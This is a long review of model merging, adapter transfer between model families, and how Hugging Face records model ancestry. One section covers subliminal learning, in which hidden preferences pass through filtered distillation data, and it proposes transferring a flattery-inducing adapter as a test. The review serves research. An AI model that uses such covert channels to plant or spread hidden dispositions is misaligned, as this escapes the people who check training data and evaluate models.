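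With strong epistasis, sex can slow adaptation. Crow and Kimura consider two mutations that are each harmful alone but useful together. In an asexual population, an individual with both mutations passes them on together, and its descendants take over. In a sexual population, such an individual will usually mate with one that has neither, and many of their offspring will inherit only one. If recombination separates the pair with probability r, a rare pair is certain to spread when its advantage exceeds r/(1 − r). For genes that are inherited independently, r is one half, so the pair would have to more than double the number of surviving offspring. For neighbouring genes that separate only 1% of the time, an advantage of just over 1% is enough.

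Crow and Kimura therefore expect selection in sexual populations to favour "good mixers", genes that are useful in many combinations. They cite two cases of acquired resistance that fit. *E. coli* had evolved resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol while reproducing asexually, and crosses between different resistant strains tended to produce less resistant offspring. Fruit flies, which reproduce sexually, had evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT, and the contributions of their chromosomes added up.

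Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) argue in *Sex as an Algorithm* that the main role of sex is to favour "mixable" gene variants, which do reasonably well with many different genetic partners. They reject the idea that recombination's purpose is to create outstanding combinations, pointing out that it breaks them up as readily as it creates them.

Suppose a new variant increases fitness by 10% alongside one of ten equally common partner genes, and reduces it by 5% alongside each of the other nine. In an asexual population, a lineage with the favourable pair has a 10% advantage and can take over. In a sexual population, recombination keeps pairing the variant with different partners. Its average effect is −3.5%, so it dies out, while a variant that adds 2% in every combination spreads. Sex in effect tests each variant in a random sample of the possible combinations. In an asexual population,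 the same mutation would have to occur in many individuals to be tested as widely.

The theory is one of several, and biologists have not agreed on why sex is so common. It also explains why imitating sex may disappoint engineers. According to Livnat and Papadimitriou, evolution with sex is effective at producing a good population, whereas someone solving a practical problem usually wants one outstanding individual. Developers of AI models mostly want one outstanding model too, but unlike organisms, they can copy files exactly, so they can merge two excellent models and still keep both.

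If the theory carries over, repeated merging and selection should favour weight changes that work alongside many others. This is still a hypothesis. Gilestro reproduced the harm from epistasis in simulations, but nobody has a way to measure how strongly two real skills depend on each other.

### One generation: three specialists

The simplest test of the Fisher-Muller effect in language models is whether a merged model can do better overall than each of its parents. Gilestro trained three adapters for the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and merged them. A program checked the answers.

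On easy tasks with the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the merged model answered 65% of the questions correctly, averaged over the three kinds of task and five training runs, while the best specialist answered 59%. Merging with TIES beat the best specialist by a statistically significant margin. Plain averaging beat it in four of the five runs, which was not quite enough for significance. The merged model also outscored the best specialist with the seven-billion-parameter version (87% to 81%) and with SmolLM2, a model from a different laboratory (66% to 61%).

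These overall scores favor breadth, and a specialist does well on one kind of task but poorly on the others. A merged model can therefore score higher overall without beating any specialist at its own task. On SmolLM2, the merged model scored 0.32 on its weakest kind of task, while the best specialist scored 0.13 on its own weakest kind. This is still the kind of combination required in the Fisher-Muller argument, since no parent was competent at everything.

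On harder tasks, averaging lost its overall advantage. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the average of the three adapters scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, although it did better on the weakest kind of task. Routing each question to the specialist trained for it scored 0.50 and was ahead in all three training runs. The gap was wider on SmolLM2, where routing scored 0.33 and averaging scored 0.17, and the average fell below the best specialist in every run. The experiment always sent each question to the right specialist, so the routing scores are a best case.

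Gilestro explains the difference between easy and hard tasks by how much skill can be lost when averaging dilutes each specialist's training. The larger Qwen model could already do most of the easy tasks before specialising, so dilution did little harm and averaging did as well as routing. On hard tasks the specialists' training made more difference, so diluting it did more harm. Task difficulty isn't the only factor, however, since routing also beat averaging on the easy tasks when the base was the weak half-billion-parameter model. Whether the benefit of routing grows steadily with the specialists' advantage is untested.

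### Six generations of language models

A single round of merging cannot show whether gains accumulate. The evolutionary searches described earlier run for many rounds, but in most of them the models learn nothing new between merges, and progress stalls once the pool has used up its initial variety. Gilestro therefore built a population whose lineages train, reproduce and merge in turn.

Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In each of six generations, every lineage learned one new skill from a public data set. The six skills were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering science questions, choosing the sensible ending of a story, finding answers in a passage, answering yes-or-no questions, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each child started with its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 examples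 of older skills to prevent forgetting.

The three lineages learned the same six skills, each in a different order. In the first two generations, a partner had learned only skills that the other lineage lacked. By the sixth generation, every lineage had learned all six, so a partner had no new skills to add.

The program merged two adapters by averaging them. It tried shares of 50/50, 30/70 and 70/30, chose one using 20 questions per skill, and tested the result on 60 others. Gilestro repeated the experiment under several rules for which lineages merged and when, with three training runs, or seeds, per rule.

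| Rule for merging | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.796 |
| Always, with another lineage | 0.27 |
| Always, with another lineage, rehearsing old skills on self-generated examples | 0.31 |
| Always, with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Only if the merged child beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| In the early generations only, then never | 0.793 |

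The population that merged only when merging helped led early, scoring 0.68 against 0.60 for the population that never merged. By the end, their scores differed by 0.004, or one or two questions out of 360. A single model that learned the six skills one after another, without a population, reached 0.80.

For three generations, lineages forced to merge with another lineage kept pace with those that never merged, but then their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Guessing in the correct format would score about 0.3 on this mixture of tests, so the collapsed models had probably lost the ability to answer in the expected format as well as the skills. Forgetting during training cannot explain the collapse, because the lineages that never merged practised their old skills in the same way, and their accuracy on the first skill they learned rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88.

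In every training run, merging with an ancestor was much less harmful than merging with a contemporary. Gilestro attributes this to shared conventions, because an ancestor answers every kind of question it knows the same way its descendant does. But ancestor and descendant also share all the weight changes from before they separated, and averaging preserves shared changes in full. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The ancestor lacks the three newest skills, so averaging dilutes them, which may be why the population that merged with ancestors still finished well below the one that never merged.

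### Why forced merging collapsed

Conflicting conventions were an obvious possible cause, since they had ruined merges between two parents in Gilestro's other experiments. Two of the six skills conflicted in this way. Both used questions with two choices, but the yes-or-no questions required "yes" or "no" and the pronoun questions required "1" or "2".

Gilestro tested the suspicion by changing when the lineages learned this pair. In one new schedule every lineage learned the two conflicting skills in the first two generations, and in another in the last two. The collapse should have moved with the conflict if the conflict set its timing, but it did not. The population with the early conflict dipped, recovered by generation 3 and collapsed from generation 5. The population with the late conflict collapsed from generation 4, before it had reached the conflicting pair. The final scores were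 0.28 and 0.39, while populations that never merged reached 0.80 and 0.78 under the same schedules.

Gilestro concludes that conflicts determine how much harm each merge does, and that some other factor, which grows over the generations, determines when lineages stop recovering. The second conclusion is well supported, but the factor has not been identified. Under every schedule, the adapters accumulated training and skills over the generations, and in the populations that had to merge, they also accumulated past merges. In Gilestro's earlier tests, longer training alone did not make pairs of adapters harder to merge, but each of those adapters had learned one kind of task instead of several in succession.

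### The prediction that failed

To test another idea from population genetics, Gilestro designed the rule that lineages merge only when merging helps. Some genes affect how often other genes recombine. Theory predicts that selection will favour more recombination when it brings together useful variants from different parents, and less when it mainly breaks up combinations that already work. Lineages that can refuse a merge should therefore refuse more often when the partner has less to offer.

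The share of refused merges rose from 0.44 in the first generation to 1.00 in the sixth, while the partners ran out of new skills to offer. Either the lack of new skills or the generation number itself could have caused the rise, because both changed at the same time.

A second schedule separated the effect of the generation from the effect of what a partner could offer. Every lineage began with the same skill, so partners had nothing to offer at first. They had the most to offer in the third generation and nothing again at the end. The share of merges refused still rose steadily, from 0.44 to 0.89. In the first generation, lineages refused equally often whether the partner's skill was entirely new to them or one they already had. Across both schedules, once Gilestro accounted for the generation, the correlation between refusals and what the partner could offer was −0.07, indistinguishable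 from zero. Each generation had only nine proposed merges, from three lineages in three training runs, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect.

The population that merged early and then stopped gives a second reason to reject the prediction. It followed a fixed schedule and never compared a child with its parent, yet it ended up doing as well as the population that could refuse to merge. Refusing helped because it ended merging in time, and judging individual partners added no measurable benefit. The practical advantage of letting lineages refuse is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance when merging should stop.

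### Faster, but no higher

Merging helped lineages gain skills sooner but did not change their final level. The Fisher-Muller argument predicts only a head start in this experiment, because the schedule eventually gave every skill to every lineage, including those that never merged. Merging could not raise the final level above about 0.80, the most one adapter could learn from all six data sets.

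The early lead of 0.08 was also much smaller than it might have been. After two generations, the three lineages had between them trained on all six skills, so a perfect merge of all three could have given one child every skill in a third of the time a lineage needs alone.

One possible reason is that the experiment had no natural selection. In organisms, an individual that combines useful genes early leaves more descendants, which can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Gilestro added selection by replacing the weakest lineage after each generation with a copy of the strongest. This raised the population's average early on, but recombination's lead was no larger than it had been without selection and was gone by generation 5. Lineages that never merged finished at 0.804, while those that merged when it helped finished at 0.793, a small deficit that appeared in every training run.

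The outcome could differ if only one lineage could learn some skills, for example because its developer had private training data. Other lineages would then permanently lack those skills unless they merged with it, so recombination could raise the final skill level as well as the speed of reaching it. Crow and Kimura describe the same limit in organisms. Without new mutations, an asexual population cannot become fitter than its best existing individual, while a sexual one can combine genes from several individuals.

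Two of Gilestro's other experiments come closer to this situation. The three puzzle specialists never trained on one another's tasks, and their merged child beat all three on easy tasks. In a simulation of 60 agents with twelve genes each, no schedule supplied the useful variants, and populations without recombination got stuck below the best achievable fitness. In the six-generation experiment, no lineage had skills that the others could never learn themselves, so it cannot show how much higher such a population of language models would get by merging.

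## Can weights carry a trait into another model family?

The language model merges described so far combined parents that shared a base model. A trait that first appears among the descendants of Meta's Llama can reach the descendants of Alibaba's Qwen through weights only if a developer can translate it from one base to the other. Researchers have tried this between increasingly different bases, starting with updated versions of a single base. The results weaken as the bases become more different, and for separately pretrained models, the older method of training one model on the other's outputs still works better.

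### From a base to its close relatives

An adapter works equally well on another copy of its own base model, and starting from it can also improve later training. *GRAFT*, a method from November 2026, picks a published adapter whose description resembles a new task and trains it further on that task. On five image tasks with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts both images and text, the adapters trained this way averaged 78.3% accuracy. New adapters of the same size, trained on the same data for equally long, averaged 76.2%. Most of the gain came from questions about text in images, where accuracy was 5.9 points higher, compared with an average of 1.2 points higher on the other four tasks.

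Reusing an adapter becomes a problem when the base has changed. The adapter's effect on a layer, BAx, depends on x, the signal (a list of numbers) that arrives from the layers below. Training fits A and B to the signals of one base. If developers then train that base further, the signals shift, and the same adapter makes a different correction from the one it learned.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, measured how much worse adapters perform when moved between image generators. They trained ordinary adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 54 pictures in a blue-flame style, then moved them to a slimmed-down version of the same generator. At rank 32, the moved adapter scored 0.247 on a measure of picture quality and fit to the prompt, 22% below the 0.315 scored by an adapter trained directly on the slimmer version. At ranks 16 and 1 the losses were 9% and 11%, but only because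 the directly trained adapters were worse. The moved adapters scored between 0.236 and 0.247 at all three ranks.

Their remedy, also called LoRA-X, restricts the adapter while it is still in training. It relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate channels:

W = UΣVᵀ

Each channel looks for one pattern in the input (a column of V) and writes one pattern to the output (a column of U), with a strength given by a number in Σ. An ordinary adapter can add new channels. LoRA-X can only make the base's 320 strongest channels stronger or weaker, so it trains just 320 numbers per matrix. To move the adapter, the researchers project its change ΔW onto the channels of the target's matrix:

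ΔW_target = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW V_t V_tᵀ

This stage requires no data or training. In the blue-flame test, the transferred LoRA-X adapter scored 0.307, slightly higher than the 0.296 scored by an adapter trained directly on the target model. Across two styles and four target models, transferred adapters scored between 5% lower and 4% higher than directly trained ones, but their images were up to 13% less varied.

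If the target's matrix is square and none of its channels has zero strength, the channels together cover every possible direction, so the projection returns ΔW unchanged. In such layers nothing is translated, and LoRA-X succeeds because of the constraint during training and because the two bases are still alike. Its success is therefore a poor guide to what would happen between unrelated models. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also calculated a transfer cost from the overlap between two models' channels. It was below 0.5 within each of two Stable Diffusion families and higher between them, and they describe transfer between families as an open challenge. In their only test on language models, they moved an adapter between two checkpoints from the same pretraining run of TinyLlama, a small open model.

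*GRAFT* instead translates the signals the adapter reads. Suppose a sentence produces the signal (2, 1) in the old base and (1, 2) in the new one because two features have swapped places. An adapter that reads only the first number gets 2 in the old base but 1 in the new one. A matrix T that swaps the numbers back restores the reading of 2. To find T for real models, the researchers ran 461 text sequences through both bases and used regression to make the new base's signals, multiplied by T, match the old base's as closely as possible. They then replaced the adapter's A matrix with ATᵀ and started training on the new task from there.

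The researchers moved adapters from the text model Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language layers are closely related. Over ten text tasks, the translated and retrained adapters averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from scratch. On individual tasks, the difference ranged from a loss of almost 1 point to a gain of 4.6 points. The translated adapters had ranks between 8 and 128, whereas the new ones always had rank 16, so some of the difference may come from size. The researchers also didn't test retraining the same adapters without T, which would show how much the translation contributed.

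### Three obstacles between separate pretraining runs

A model from another pretraining run can differ from the adapter's own base in ways that further training of one base does not produce.

The most obvious obstacle to moving an adapter into another model family is a difference in shape. If one model's layers pass on vectors of 4,096 numbers and the other's pass on vectors of 2,048, the matrices of an adapter trained on the first won't fit the second. The models may also have different numbers of layers, so that layer 20 of one has no clear counterpart in the other.

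The second difference is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens. Token 500 may be a whole English word for one model and part of a Chinese word for the other. This rules out averaging the tables that hold one row of weights per token. The mismatch matters less for adapters, which usually change layers further in.

The third is the arrangement of features inside the network, the numbering problem described earlier. Unlike a mismatch in shape, a mismatch in arrangement produces no error message. The adapter attaches and runs but reads the wrong features.

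### Cross-LoRA's geometric translation

In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer adapters between Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma without data or training. Their method takes the 320 strongest channels of the corresponding weight matrices in both models, calculates a linear map that aligns the source's channels with the target's, and projects the adapter onto the aligned channels. This takes less than 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

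The alignment step can always map the source's channels exactly onto the target's, even for two matrices of random numbers, because the channels in each set are at right angles to each other. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the matched channels have similar functions. After this fit, the aligned channels are the target's own and the source's channels drop out of the calculation, leaving a projection like the one in LoRA-X, which does not rearrange features. The published formula for this projection also works only if the two matrices are the same size.

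Xia and colleagues tested four target models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each translated adapter with the untouched target and with a new adapter trained on the target. In 12 of the 16 cases, the translated adapter's score was within 0.3% of the untouched model's. Averaged over all 16 cases, the scores in their table give a relative gain of about 0.7% for translated adapters and 1.3% for new ones. Their text reports 0.85% and 0.98%, which understates the difference.

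The clearest test is HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the sensible continuation of a short description, because training helped most there. The translated adapters produced almost none of that improvement. A new adapter raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the translated one raised it to 56.7%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the new adapter added 2 points and the translated one added 0.15.

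Two results on difficult school science questions look better. Gemma-2-2B improved from 71.4% to 75.2%, a larger gain than with a new adapter, and Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.4% to 70.7% with an adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Resizing the Qwen adapter to fit Llama, without projecting it, gave only 68.2%, so the projection made a difference. On the easier science questions, resizing did about as well as projecting (83.2% against 83.3%). Small changes to a model's weights can also improve a score for unrelated reasons, for example by making the model more likely to answer in the expected format. Transferring an adapter trained on an unrelated task in the same way would show whether the science training was responsible.

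### Matching units by what they respond to

Projection uses only the weights, which reveal little about which features of two models correspond. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, a paper from February 2026, match the models' activity instead. They then fuse part of a source model's weights into a target model of a different size or design:

1. Run the same small set of texts through both models and record how strongly each unit responds.
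2. For every pair of units, one from each model, calculate a cost of 1 minus the correlation between their responses. Units with a correlation of 0.9 have a cost of 0.1.
3. Find the cheapest plan for distributing the source's units over the target's. This is an optimal transport problem, a kind of problem first posed about moving piles of earth with the least work.
4. Match the layers in the same way, using the total cost of matching their units.
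5. Use the plans to rewrite the source's weights in terms of the target's units.
6. In each layer of the target, select the units that respond most strongly to the texts, and move their weights a small part of the way towards the rewritten ones.

For one pair of layers, the rewritten matrix is

W̃ = Q_out W_source Q_inᵀ

where Q_in and Q_out are the transport plans for the layer's inputs and outputs. A plan rarely pairs units one to one. If a target unit responds partly like one source unit and partly like another, it receives a mixture of their weights, so the method blends within the source model before it blends the source with the target.

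Developers can stop after fusing the weights or train the target further while keeping the fused part fixed. Most of the experiments moved weights from eight-billion-parameter Llama models into versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama that others had specialised in one language. On a broad knowledge test in Malay, the target's average over five subject groups rose from 41.7% to 44.5% with fusion alone and to 46.5% with further training. In Indonesian, the average rose only from 38.4% to 39.2% with fusion alone and to 39.3% with further training.

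Further training may account for much of the Malay gain. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with two larger sources, one with eight billion parameters, the same size as the target, and one with 32 billion. After training, the average was 45.9% with the original one-billion source, 46.5% with the eight-billion source and 46.9% with the largest, so a source 32 times the size added only about 1 point. If fusion mainly passed on the source's knowledge, a much more knowledgeable source should have made more difference. The researchers report that their method also beats ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, but they chart this comparison as normalised scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

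These Llama models come from one developer and one series, so fusing them does not test transfer between families. The finance experiment does, because it fused Qwen2.5-7B into a small Llama model that had been trained on financial text. Accuracy averaged 32% before fusion, 34% after it and 35% after further training. Fusion raised accuracy by 1 point on business ethics and by 5 on microeconomics, though further training then lowered the microeconomics score by 2. Each of the three tests has at most a few hundred questions, so gains this small are weak evidence. With Qwen as the source, fusion followed by further training also improved the Malay and Indonesian models.

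The best mixing fraction was between 0.05 and 0.15, so even the selected units kept at least 85% of their own weights. Larger fractions reduced the scores in several subjects. Inheriting a trait this way is close to the dilution that Jenkin described.

### The Darwin family's one distant cross

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, report an evolutionary merging system from the Korean company VIDRAFT that can "breed" models with different architectures. Its best-documented result, Darwin-27B-Opus, merges two models with the same architecture, Qwen3.5-27B and a version of the same base trained on reasoning examples written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The merged model scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 85.5% and 86.2% for its parents.

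Darwin-4B-Genesis is the only model in the family whose parents have different bases. One parent descends from Gemma and the other is Qwen3.5-4B. The child scored about 60% on GPQA Diamond. The same table lists 85.0% for the Gemma parent, but the two scores are probably not comparable because the parent's appears to be a majority vote over eight attempts. Kim and colleagues state that the child outperforms both parents on selected tests, and they highlight its 92% on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture. Without the parents' scores on that test, the 92% doesn't show that the child inherited anything from Qwen, since a child that took very little from Qwen would perform much like its Gemma parent.

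The method also gives reason for doubt. The system decides which matrices to combine by scoring each pair on the matrices' role in the network, their dimensions and their shape. This addresses the first of the three obstacles but not the arrangement of features. The merging formula also combines each parent's changes from a shared base, and Gemma and Qwen don't share one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their high-performing models need parents with a common base, and that merging across bases in general is still an open problem.

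### Sending the skill as examples

Distillation avoids all these difficulties because it passes on behaviour and leaves the student's own training to find suitable weights. The models' shapes and internal features don't have to match, and neither do their tokenisers if the teacher supplies ordinary text. But the developer needs inputs to query the teacher with, and has to train the student.

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) used distillation to move adapters to a new base model when their original training data are no longer available. For example, a cloud provider may host a customer's adapter without being allowed to keep the customer's data. While the data are still available, the developer trains the adapter and a filter to distinguish real task questions from artificial ones. Later, the new base model writes artificial questions from five saved examples, and the filter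 discards those that look artificial. The old base model with its adapter answers the rest, and a new adapter on the new base model is trained on those answers.

The quality of the questions affects how well the transfer works. In a transfer from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, the unmodified target model averaged 37.9% on 27 reasoning tasks. Distilling on random Wikipedia text gave 37.3%, and using only the five saved examples gave 39.8%. Artificial questions gave 42.0% without the filter and 43.4% with it.

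The method also worked between families. The table shows transfers from Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B, using a filter based on Llama.

| Test | Llama with its adapter | Untouched Gemma | Gemma with the new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 reasoning tasks | 43.3% | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| 57 knowledge tasks | 45.9% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| Python programming | 27.2% | 37.9% | 48.7% |
| School mathematics | 19.6% | 40.6% | 41.6% |

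The teacher was better than the unmodified student only on the reasoning tasks, so the student can have acquired a higher level of skill from it only on those tasks. Gemma's programming score rose by almost 11 points after training on answers from a model that was much worse at programming. The examples probably showed Gemma, which had no chat training, what kind of answer the test requires, and so let it use skill it already had. Wang and colleagues do not compare their results with adapters trained for Gemma on the original data, which would show how much performance is lost by using artificial examples instead.

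In another experiment, they moved the reasoning adapters twice, first from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B and then to Gemma-7B, where the average was 45.0%. A skill can thus pass through a series of models whose weights have no common ancestor. The new adapter can also be of a different kind from the old one, so the old adapter's weights are clearly not what is transferred. When the researchers used prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial input tokens and leaves the layers unchanged, Gemma-7B acquired the skills of a smaller Gemma's LoRA adapters about as well as it did with LoRA (44.0% against 43.6%).

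The next table compares the methods. Gains in points are differences in accuracy.

| Method | Most distant pair tested | Needs at the time of transfer | Against the untouched target | Against a new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-X | Versions of one image generator; two checkpoints of one language model | No data or training, but a specially trained adapter | Not reported | 5% lower to 4% higher on two picture styles |
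| Cross-LoRA | Qwen to Llama | No data or training | About 0.7% higher | New adapters gained 1.3% |
| GRAFT | Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL | Sample texts, task data and training | Not reported | 1.2 points higher |
| Transport and Merge | Qwen to Llama | Sample texts; training optional | 2 points higher on finance, 3 with training | Normalised comparison with fine-tuning only |
| Trans-LoRA | Llama to Gemma | Five examples, a filter, the old model and training | 0.7 to 10.8 points higher | Not reported |

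No method in the table moves a published adapter into an unrelated family both reliably and with little compute. Cross-LoRA needs little compute but usually leaves the target unchanged. The methods with clearer gains involve training, and Trans-LoRA's training takes about ten hours per task on one graphics card. A developer who has the task data might as well train a new adapter directly.

### Traits that are not visible in the examples

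Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, then trained a student model on the lists. The student came to prefer the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) builds on this experiment.

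The first study of subliminal learning, by Cloud and colleagues, suggested that it works only between models with the same starting weights. They found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and they offered a theoretical explanation. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, a small training step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's on any input also tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction. The student can then pick up changes unrelated to the examples. In this account, subliminal learning depends on shared ancestry almost as much as weight averaging does.

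Hadley and Gultepe (August 2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They argue that the link between, say, owls and certain numbers is an accident of a model's weights and has no meaning that another model could share. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If meaningful links carried the preference, the noise should have overwhelmed them. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in an eight-billion-parameter Llama. This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a preference. But teacher and student were the same model in every run, so the experiment could not show whether transfer requires this.

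In October 2026, Tang and colleagues found that they don't. They used small models from two open research families, Pythia and OLMo, which let them vary the starting weights, training data, data order and model size separately. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased one, and counted how many of the biased teacher's students beat every control.

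| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

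Chance alone would seldom put more than about 4% of students in the last row above every control, so transfer between the families is real, though much weaker and less frequent than transfer within one model. Shared starting weights therefore help a great deal but are not required. The strongest effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after training long enough to harm the student's general command of language, which a developer would normally avoid.

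Tang and colleagues also used a richer form of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired more of the preference from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

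In this second setting, the signal may not be very hidden. Filtering removed mentions of animals from the text but left the most informative part of the signal, the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When the researchers excluded these names from the calculation in a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from the smallest Pythia model to the next larger one.

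How often the teacher uses each number may partly explain how lists of numbers transfer a preference. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher started a list with each number. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% did. Two models trained on similar text might share some associations between animals and numbers, which would help a preference pass between them, but the experiments don't establish this.

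The experiments cover preferences for animals, trees and colours in mostly small models with compatible tokenisers. They provide little evidence of how strongly a large commercial model would affect another company's model. Other kinds of data may transmit preferences more effectively than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text that had been filtered.

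### Skills and dispositions

None of the studies described here shows a behavioural trait, as opposed to a task skill, passing from one model family to another through weights. Xia and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions, and Cui and colleagues measured knowledge and competence in a language. Cui and colleagues warn that fusion could pass on a source model's biases or unsafe behaviour, but they did not test for either. LoRA-X transferred picture style, the closest thing to a disposition in these experiments, but only between closely related models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, preferences did pass between families, but through data rather than weights.

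A disposition might be easier to translate than a skill. Hadley and Gultepe gave some of their teachers a preference by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the signal at a single layer. The adapters of students that learned from these teachers added a similar vector, most strongly at that layer. A developer would need to find only one matching direction in the other model to move this kind of trait, whereas a skill such as programming presumably depends on many. But students whose teachers had received the same preference through written instructions showed no such simple pattern, so not every disposition takes this form.

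A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could train an adapter that makes a Llama model flatter its users, translate the adapter for Qwen without using any examples of flattery, and measure how often the Qwen model flatters. They would need to compare that rate with the rates for an unmodified Qwen model and for one given a translated adapter of the same size trained on an unrelated task.

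## How much merging and adapter sharing takes place?

On Hugging Face, adapters make up about 41% of the derived models with a recorded parent, and merges about 2%. But much ancestry goes unrecorded, and publishing an adapter doesn't by itself pass a trait to anyone else's model.

### How Hugging Face records descent

A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face can name the model or models it came from. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) lists four kinds of derived model: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations. The parent's name goes into a tag that researchers can collect automatically. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these tags. They found 191,072 pairs of a parent and a fine-tuned child, and described merges as much rarer than the other kinds. Some lineages in their data were nearly 40 generations deep.

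Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected 2.56 million model records up to 3 February 2026. They identified each model's parent from its tags, or from other fields when no tag named one. After they cleaned the data, their network contained 685,139 models, of which 61,386 had no recorded parent. The table shows the rest.

| Kind of derived model | Number | Share |
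|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 | 41.4% |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 | 37.3% |
| Quantizations | 124,908 | 19.1% |
| Merges | 14,455 | 2.2% |

The categories total about 29,000 more than the number of models in the network, so some models are probably counted in two of them. Even so, there were roughly 19 adapters for every merge.

The counting method may exaggerate the gap. An adapter's configuration file names its base model, and Wei and colleagues used that entry when the tag was missing. Their fallback fields include nothing similar for merges, so they may have missed a larger share of merges.

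### What the record leaves out

Naming a parent model is optional, and nobody checks whether the named parent is correct. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent, but others have one that their makers did not disclose. In June 2024, for example, other developers showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

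Documentation also gets shorter from one generation of models to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's.

Researchers can recover some missing parents from the weights themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir read a small sample of weights from each model, always at the same positions. Since most merging rules produce a weighted sum of the parents, the child's sample y should be approximately the same weighted sum of the parents' samples:

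y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

A regression estimates the shares α, which are constrained to add up to 1. Without this constraint the regression fails, because models from one family have such similar weights that many different mixtures fit almost equally well. The constraint makes the regression compare the models' changes from their base instead of their full weights.

For one merge made with DARE and TIES, the method estimated the parents' shares to within 0.011 of the published values. It works only if the true parents are among the candidates, and it cannot detect distillation, which leaves no such trace in the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir have so far mapped the ancestry of 55 models, too few to correct the counts for the whole platform.

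### Resemblance in labels, weights and behaviour

The close resemblance between sibling models described earlier also depends on what developers record. Laufer and colleagues measured it by comparing how often each term appears in two models' metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. They found the same pattern in the text of the model cards.

Shared software may explain part of the resemblance. About 30% of derived models have model cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to tools for making fine-tunes and adapters. Two siblings made with the same tool can therefore share card text that their parent lacks.

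The weights probably show the opposite pattern, because the task vectors of different tasks are usually nearly at right angles. Two children that are each at a distance of 1 from their parent would then be about 1.41 apart, so each is closer to the parent than to its sibling.

Behaviour is a third measure. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used the average results of a model's recorded relatives, including the parents of merged models, to predict how it would answer test questions. Across 200 models from many families, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.52. Part of that correlation may reflect size, because relatives often have the same number of parameters.

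Among 18 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, all the same size, the correlation was 0.37. It was 0.61 for a test of multi-step reasoning and 0.18 for following instructions. Eighteen models are too few to establish the difference, but Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than they change complex reasoning.

### One family up close

Merges are much more common in some parts of Hugging Face than in others. Tamura and colleagues list 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family, all taken from the platform's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on six tests. Of these, 81 are merges and 62 are fine-tunes. Merging takes little compute, and Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of the leaderboard. The family's high share of merges is therefore more representative of people who compete on test scores than of everyone who uses Qwen2.5-7B.

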